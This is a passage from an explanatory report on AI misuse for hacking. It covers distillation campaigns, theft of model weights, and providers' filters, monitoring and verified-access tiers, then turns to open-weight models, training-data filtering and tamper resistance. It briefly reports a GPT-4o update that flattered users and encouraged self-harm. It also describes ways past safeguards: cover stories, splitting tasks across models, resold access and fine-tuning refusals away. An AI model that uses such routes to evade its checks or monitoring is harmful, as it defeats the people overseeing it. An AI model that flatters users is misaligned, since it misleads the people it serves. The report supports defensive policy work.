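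Querying the model costs little. At about $85 per 100 million tokens, the average price of AISI's test runs with Claude Opus in July 2026, 28.8 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each would cost roughly $120,000. Answers cost more than questions, and AISI's mix of the two may have been unusually cheap, but even at ten times the price the total would be only $1.2 million.

A developer also needs a good base model to train on the stronger model's answers. Distillation can replace much of the work of making specialised training data, but somebody still has to train the base model and then train it again on those answers. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have large computing clusters and skilled staff for this work. A small group could distil one narrow skill into an existing open-weight model, using the answers as examples for fine-tuning.

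### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Lawfare reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models.

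Anthropic made a second, larger accusation in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, collects the company's figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
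| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The Alibaba figure covers almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a keen ordinary customer might make. A provider therefore has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as payment methods, start times and the content of requests. The three US agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share information with each other, because the campaigns spread their requests over several providers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

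In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and using it to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he also defended "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation, so the administration objected to covert copying, not distillation itself.

The agencies' advisory followed in September. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

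The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give is still inconsistent with these release dates.

According to Gordeev (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*, Anthropic also reported in September that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work.

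In November the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Under Finding 3, the paper concludes that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Bot Mutiny's account shows that this finding relies on the September advisory, so it is not a separate confirmation, although the committees also had classified briefings and spoke to AI developers. The finding also criticises American firms, citing a Forbes report that US data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs.

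China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation against Moonshot AI. It also called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These claims are somewhat at odds, but distillation in general is common in both countries. Alibaba's denial, reported by SCSP, concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

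### How much did distillation contribute?

Chinese developers very likely collected answers from American models on a large scale. Providers can see the accounts and the requests, and several companies reported this kind of collection. Identifying who was behind an account is harder, and the published counts come from companies that compete with the accused. None of this evidence directly measures how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

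Two specialists doubt that distillation was decisive. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". OpenAI says it is a victim of distillation, so Ball had little reason to play it down. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought the effect of distillation was overstated and that changes in how developers train models were making it less important.

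SCSP recognises that Chinese developers have made real engineering gains, but warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish these from gains due to distillation. It reads Epoch AI's general capability index as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November. The agencies date several of the distillation campaigns to 2025. Large-scale copying evidently did not guarantee catching up, though the gap might have been wider without it.

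Kimi K3 did well on general tests in July but completed none of ExploitBench's 41 exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit development, and a model trained on it would have the same gap. If this explanation is right, a provider that refuses dangerous requests also protects its model's hacking skill from being copied.

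The idea is plausible, but Moonshot AI may not have given exploit development much attention. The gap was also short-lived among Chinese models. Z.ai, another of the accused companies, released GLM-5.3 within weeks, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits. GLM-5.3 had practiced in controlled environments, without depending on a teacher's answers. Moonshot AI's next model improved too. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports AISI's December finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on its new cyber ranges, at about $42 per successful attack. Ranges test whole intrusions rather than browser exploits, so this does not show that Moonshot AI closed the gap seen in July. Still, blocking requests seems to delay the spread of hacking skill by months at most when a well-equipped developer wants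 to train it directly.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets all of its capabilities at once, including those that the provider's filters hide from customers. The thief needs to break into a well-defended company or recruit an insider, and then needs enough chips to run the model. The thief avoids paying for training but still has to pay to run the model, and the copy does not improve when the developer releases a better model.

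The known leaks of model weights have happened without break-ins. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Industrial espionage against AI companies does happen. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, but these were designs for training infrastructure, not a finished model.

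Google Threat Intelligence Group observed no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. It suggested that one reason is that spies once had to break into a company to copy its technology, but can now learn a good deal by paying for hosted access. This is only partly reassuring, because Google sees only some groups and systems, and a company might never notice a theft if the thief left no trace, since it would still have the weights.

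*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of security for model weights. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
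| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's researchers thought that reaching the fifth level would take years of work and probably the help of national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its weights, designed to stop sophisticated attackers other than states. These roughly correspond to RAND's third level, although Anthropic uses its own scale and did not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders. Companies' claims about their own defences are also hard to check, since publishing the details would help thieves.

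Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights of a very large model might fill a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. A steady outward flow of that length would be easy to notice in a system that normally sends out only short answers. The limit helps protect against a remote hacker, but does less against an insider who can change it or carry a disk out of the building.

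### What criminals and states are likely to choose

Open-weight models matter far more to criminals than the other routes. Many criminals, like the attackers who run DeepSeek's models with ARTEX, may not even fine-tune the models they use. A gang that wants something better can fine-tune a published model for thousands of dollars without anyone's permission. Distillation helps them less, because an attacker who can already get useful answers from a closed model can use those answers directly. Criminals therefore depend heavily on what large developers publish, and most of their progress comes from new releases.

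The difficulty varies by state. A government without an AI industry is in much the same position as a well-funded gang, though it has more patience and better hackers. China can train its own models, and distillation helps its developers do so more cheaply. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which researchers linked to the military distilled American models into small specialised ones that run on local machines. Those papers concern defence work in general, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking, but a small private model would also be useful for espionage.

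Theft is probably the least common route and the most useful one to a capable state. It would be most useful when an American company has a model far ahead of anything published and refuses to sell access to it, because there would be no answers to distil and no open-weight equivalent to download. Only a few intelligence agencies could plausibly get past such a company's defences and also supply the hardware to run the stolen model.

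## What can a company do to stop misuse of the models it hosts?

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, train the model to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, look for suspicious patterns across sessions, close accounts and warn victims. These measures stop some attackers and expose others, but they also hinder security professionals, who make many of the same requests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore moved towards strict filters for the public and looser ones for customers who prove who they are and why they need looser filters.

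### Identity checks

An ordinary customer can usually open an account with an email address and a payment method. The provider can ban the account but knows little about who is behind it. Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs used 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a well-organised group can easily get past such checks.

Providers ask for more proof of identity when a customer wants help with sensitive work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to present a physical government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks deter casual criminals and give investigators a name to start from, but they do much less against someone who takes over an account after its owner has passed them. Live deepfakes, which attackers have used against cryptocurrency exchanges,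 might also defeat a selfie check.

These checks delay honest users and take away some of their privacy. A researcher who works under a pseudonym, for example, has to reveal their real name to the provider.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is built into the weights, so it needs no extra computation when the model runs, and the model can consider the whole conversation. It works best against people who state a criminal purpose or ask for something no honest person would need. A believable cover story often gets past it, and the attacker in the OALABS case could usually get what he wanted by rewording a request. The model may also refuse a professional who has a good reason for asking.

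A company can screen for misuse with filters that are separate from the main model. The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. One classifier can check the request before the main model starts work, and another can check the answer as it is generated and cut it off. Another kind of filter, a probe, checks the main model's internal activity for signs of misuse. A separate filter may block a request even when a cover story has led the main model to comply, and the company can improve the filter without retraining the main model.

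Guru and colleagues report that the filters on Anthropic's most capable models now block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, Anthropic directs customers to its verification programme. Anyone can still have Claude review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts. But Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt customers who analyse malware or test whether an exploit works, both routine jobs for defenders.

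### How often filters are wrong

The clearest published figures on blocking misuse come from outside cybersecurity. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers meant to stop people getting help with chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Of 10,000 artificially generated prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary customers' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The classifiers added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model.

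Filters against hacking probably do worse than this. Very few honest customers need detailed help with a nerve agent, but thousands of people break into computers for a living with the owners' permission. A hacking filter therefore has to allow some of the requests these professionals make and block others.

When nearly all customers are honest, even a filter with a low error rate can block more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure, though any realistic one would be low), and that a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 4,000 honest ones, or about 42 honest requests for each malicious one. A single blocked request is therefore poor evidence that a customer is a criminal.

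Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from each failure, but providers can also look for runs of blocked requests.

Anthropic acknowledges that its filters still sometimes block permitted work by verified professionals, though it gives no rate. In an email to one applicant in September, Anthropic (2026) said that approved users could report suspected mistakes through a form and that its staff would review the block. This process helps improve the filter but is not much use to someone in the middle of responding to a break-in.

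### Monitoring, bans and warnings

An intrusion consists of many requests, most of which look innocent by themselves because people often have good reasons to list the machines on a network, try a password or compress a folder. Monitoring means looking at whole sessions, and at all the sessions of one account, to see what the requests accomplish together. Anthropic used automated systems and human investigators to find the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.

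Counting the techniques an account uses is not enough to detect misuse, because GTG-1002 did not stand out by that measure. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect how people use an agent, such as whether they let it carry out many steps unattended, choose its own next move inside a network, or use external tools. This is difficult because honest programmers and testers use agents in the same way. About 80% of the banned accounts had used Claude Code, an ordinary product for programmers.

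Monitoring also requires the provider to keep customers' requests, which may contain confidential code or details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without data retention, but its verification programme requires retention by default so that it can monitor for misuse. Its staff can review what the automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for their internal work when they join the programme. Anthropic accepts less ability to monitor these customers, who have unusually strong access, presumably because it trusts them more.

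Banning an account stops work in progress on it, but the attacker keeps the exploits the model has already written and any access gained to a victim's network. The attacker may also return quickly. During the distillation campaigns, Anthropic saw new accounts replace banned ones within hours. Identity checks make bans more effective, because a verified account takes much longer to replace. They also make a mistaken ban more serious, because an honest customer can't simply open another account.

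The provider may know about a break-in before the victim does, because stolen data can pass through the model. But Anthropic's investigation of the September 2025 espionage campaign took ten days, far longer than a fast intrusion. A warning that late can help a victim remove the intruder and replace stolen passwords, but it will seldom prevent the theft. Reports to the police can lead to arrests, whereas a company can only close accounts. A mistaken report does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the customer may face an investigation.

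### Access by verified need

A provider can loosen the filters on a customer's account once the customer has proved who they are and described their work. These checks help because the provider can't tell a security tester from an attacker by the wording of a request. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a free programme of this kind for its Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. In October it divided the programme into three tiers and added its Mythos models.

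| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
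| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, because each review is done with the US government |

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These rules would keep out most criminals who invent a security company to get access. They also keep out a competent firm founded last month. Independent researchers can't get help with developing exploits, however skilled they are.

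Anthropic considers both an organisation's competence and the legal environment it works in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service with traffic), mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference. Anthropic told the September applicant that it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of a customer's status. A tester who wants to simulate a ransomware attack on a client must therefore build the ransomware without Claude.

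A verified account is worth stealing, so Anthropic also sets rules for how customers protect it. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys. Organisations in the higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

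OpenAI introduced two tiers of its Daybreak programme in August, according to *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red covers vulnerability research, checking exploits and security testing, and includes models built for those jobs. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*.

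The newest of the specialist models, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered it to only a few approved customers because of the danger of misuse. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) says that an organisation needs Daybreak Red access and then a further approval to use the model. Red customers must log in with more than a password and use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's logins in one place.

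TrustList also repeats OpenAI's figure of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for its specialist predecessor. GPT-6 Astra, the general model, had scored 42.4%. If OpenAI tested Cyber and Astra in the same way, approved customers get a model that is modestly more skilled than Astra, and the greater benefit may be that it refuses them less often. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company also trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set for a test. This reduces accidents, but does not stop a customer from setting limits that allow crimes.

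Google tried selective access earlier and on a smaller scale. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations and professionals for research.

All these programmes verify the customer but cannot verify every task. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it has to take their word for it. A dishonest employee at an approved firm could still use the model to attack a stranger's network. However, they would be using a monitored account at a company that knows their name, which is a considerable deterrent.

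### From Mythos Preview to the November pause

Staged release applies the same idea to a whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in the main operating systems and browsers. The company kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. This approach keeps a capability scarce only until a competitor releases a similar model, and Happe and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with comparable abilities, in the same month.

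In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, based partly on which tasks it allowed. The Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS (2026) reports that this was the first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking skill on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI released it to some organisations, restricted that version to defensive uses and planned to open the more advanced functions step by step through Daybreak. Far more people can benefit from a model released this way than from one kept private. But the same model can do both the permitted and the forbidden work, so the restrictions work only as well as the filters that enforce them.

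Anthropic made broadly similar changes in October, six months after it withheld Mythos Preview. An individual with a passport and a paid plan could apply to use a later Mythos model for defensive work.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.

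The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The release pause, by contrast, is aimed directly at criminals and lasts until the filters improve.

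Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and they may be able to check whether the filters have improved.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices at one company push others to adopt them, partly because job candidates and customers notice. The restricted releases at OpenAI fit that account, although OpenAI had its own reasons to worry about what its models could do. Competition is the argument against relying on restraint. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so if one waits much longer than that for better filters, a competitor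 may already have released an equivalent model. Amodei wants legislation partly for this reason.

### Divided work and resold access

An attacker can spread a job over several accounts so that none of them looks suspicious. A provider can look for links between the accounts, as with distillation, but this is much harder when the attacker uses several providers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a version of this in which a strong model did the difficult but innocent parts of a task and a weaker, less restricted model did the rest. The combination succeeded at harmful tasks far more often than either model alone. The strong model had refused everything it should have, so better filters on it would not have helped much.

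Providers can share information about suspicious customers, as US agencies advised them to do about distillation. But the evidence is private conversations, and most people whose requests look odd have done nothing wrong. Providers that compete for the same customers also have commercial reasons to share little about them.

Resold access causes a different problem, because the person using the model is not the account holder the provider is monitoring. Some sellers steal paying customers' access keys, and others open accounts under false names and sell access to them. The buyer can use a capable model without identifying themselves to the provider, and if the provider closes the account, the seller can supply another. When many buyers share one account, their requests are also mixed together, so no single attack stands out.

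The trade in stolen access to hosted models is older than the current wave of attacks. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models, and estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. In December that year Microsoft sued a group that had taken its customers' exposed credentials, tampered with the safeguards on its hosted AI services and resold access to them. The buyers were making abusive images, but the same method would work for hackers. The NCSC now lists illegally resold access among the causes of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

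Anthropic restricts resale by its verified customers. Approval covers work on a customer's own systems, and the customer must apply separately for each service it offers to clients. In the simplest permitted arrangement, a security firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report, so the client never sends the model a request or sees its raw output. Anthropic can remove a customer who serves others without approval.

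Monitoring is also harder when customers use a model through a legitimate intermediary. Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic requires by default. Anthropic has therefore limited its programme on Bedrock to organisations with a data retention exemption while it works on wider access.

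The strict rules on keys and logins apply to customers who have asked for reduced safeguards. Ordinary accounts are easier to steal or open in bulk, and the OALABS attacker attacked using a stolen copy of an ordinary programming tool. The provider still depends mainly on refusals, filters and monitoring to stop misuse of ordinary accounts.

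## What can limit misuse once a model's weights are public?

No known measure reliably prevents misuse of a model after its developer has published the weights, so the most useful decisions come before release. Companies that run open-weight models for customers can refuse requests and close accounts, but they have no influence over people who run a model on their own machines.

### What publication changes

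In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If somebody discovered a serious danger in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop offering it but could not recall the copies. ARTEX likewise kept spreading after its author withdrew the code. A developer also can't monitor or ban the people who run copies of an open-weight model, and those people can undo most of its built-in safeguards.

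### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can limit misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this protection survives retraining. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats, and the strictest filter removed 8 to 10% of all documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

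The filtered models did no better than guessing on one test of the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after their original training.

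The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get, because the dataset they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Filtering also didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gave it, such as a scientific paper.

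Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering made the models durable in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested two of the same models with a short attack of 293 steps. The filtered model at first learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, but it caught up under different conditions that an attacker could easily arrange. It answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On questions it had not seen, it scored 54%, against the unfiltered model's 60%, so filtering may still have helped a little, though three runs are too few to be sure.

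In a more general, mathematical argument, Rosati and colleagues also construct an example of a model that contains no information about a subject yet learns it in a single step. A lack of knowledge at release therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make an unwanted subject harder for a model to relearn by training against it from the start. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with one trained on all the text.

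| Number of weights | Medical text needed after filtering alone | Medical text needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

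The advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than these. But catching up still took very little training, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest of the four. Rosati and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a model that relearns slowly under the attacks researchers tried may relearn quickly under others.

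### Would this work for hacking?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Some hacking knowledge, such as how a particular exploit works, is of the first kind. But a hacking agent also has to write programs, understand other people's code and follow a long plan, and it can learn these skills from harmless material.

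OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that these general skills matter a lot. Before publishing the model, the company tried to make it as good at hacking as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A developer would want to fix all of these problems in an ordinary programming assistant, and doing so would probably make it better at hacking too.

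Filtering text would also not have prevented the most worrying recent gain among open-weight models, which is GLM-5.3's skill at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai trained the model in that skill through practice, so the relevant decision was which exercises to give it.

Even in biology, dangerous material is hard to separate from harmless material. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found that a model trained simply to refuse dangerous biology questions also refused 97 of 166 ordinary questions about viruses. They cut this to 33 with a method that works only while a provider controls the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards good data. Programming has a lot of such mixed material, because a manual on avoiding a security flaw usually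 has to explain the flaw.

Experiments in removing hacking knowledge from models have had mixed results. *SHRED* (2026), a method for making a trained model forget information, lowered a small model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge by only about three to five percentage points. Stronger settings lowered it further but ruined the model's general knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) did much better with the same model and test, lowering the score from 43.1% to 26.5%, where guessing would give 25%, with little change in general knowledge. But this method redirects the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so people who run the model themselves can leave the method out. Neither experiment tested whether the model could break into computer systems.

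Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. Developers also have a commercial reason not to filter heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives strong coding ability as an example of a capability that honest users value highly and attackers could misuse.

Some people object to removal even if it works. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents with offensive skills, and suggests restricting the deepest attack capabilities to authorised users. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters let a government or company suppress any information it dislikes. This second objection is weaker for hacking than for politics or history, but a filter built for hacking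 is easy to adapt to those subjects.

### Safeguards that are meant to resist removal

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge in ways meant to be hard to reverse. Researchers who propose such defences often report that the methods withstand thousands of steps of retraining. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences of this kind fail after several hundred steps when independent testers attack them.

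*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these independent tests. It applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, including five versions that other researchers had hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more willing, specific and convincing help. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while reducing the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. *TamperBench* tested trained refusals, not filtered training data, so it doesn't settle the dispute over *Deep Ignorance*.

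An attacker who wants a model's help with hacking may have few safeguards to remove. UK AISI described its July tests of open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly when asked to work out, without the source code, how a program functioned, but these refusals did not stop the testers. Kimi K3 attempted everything that UK AISI and CAISI asked of it, including exploit development. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss, an American model with extensive safety training, never refused in OpenAI's own hacking tests.

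This willingness is partly deliberate, because security professionals need help with the same work. The developer of a closed model can leave it fairly permissive and rely on filters and account checks to catch criminals, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one level of permissiveness for everyone.

### Testing before publication

Developers can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, so they need to know before release what an attacker could turn it into. Testing only the release version will underestimate this, because attackers can train the model further.

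Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how much an attacker could improve the model's hacking ability through further training. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and then tested it on harder ones. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and it still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. On five simulated networks, every model failed unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, partly because of these results.

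The test was unusually thorough, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training exercises included no real zero-days and that the model might have achieved more with a better agent framework. Kimi K3 completed a whole cyber range less than a year later, so the same test could easily come out differently with a current model.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, reasoning that a release adds little danger if attackers can already get something as good. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level without any single developer having made a large difference. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well.

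Few developers publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. The companies may have run tests privately, but outsiders can't check.

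Government testers can warn defenders about what a model can do before its weights are public, if they get access in time. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. This gave defenders a few days' warning, but the findings did not stop the release.

### Releasing in stages

If a developer hosts a model before publishing its weights, it can use the interval to watch for unexpected misuse, improve the safeguards or decide not to publish. The eleven days for Kimi K3, or the two weeks by which Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, is very little time for this. A criminal who knows that the weights are coming can also wait for them to avoid being seen.

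A developer could instead give the weights to selected researchers first, but Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after being released this way. Casper and colleagues describe technical compromises that would let people use part of a model without holding all of it. For example, the developer could publish most of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. The constant communication between the two parts makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and a useful hacking agent needs billions.

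### Licences, download sites and hosts

Developers often publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A licence can influence a company that has a reputation and assets to lose, but it does not deter a thief, who is already breaking more serious laws.

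Download sites have more practical influence. Hugging Face listed more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, and thousands of its listings are copies whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Taking these down would make them harder for casual users to find, although people could still share them elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that such sites struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, because testing the constant stream of uploads is expensive. Researchers have developed ways to tell from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. If these methods became reliable, a site could at least find the descendants of a dangerous model.

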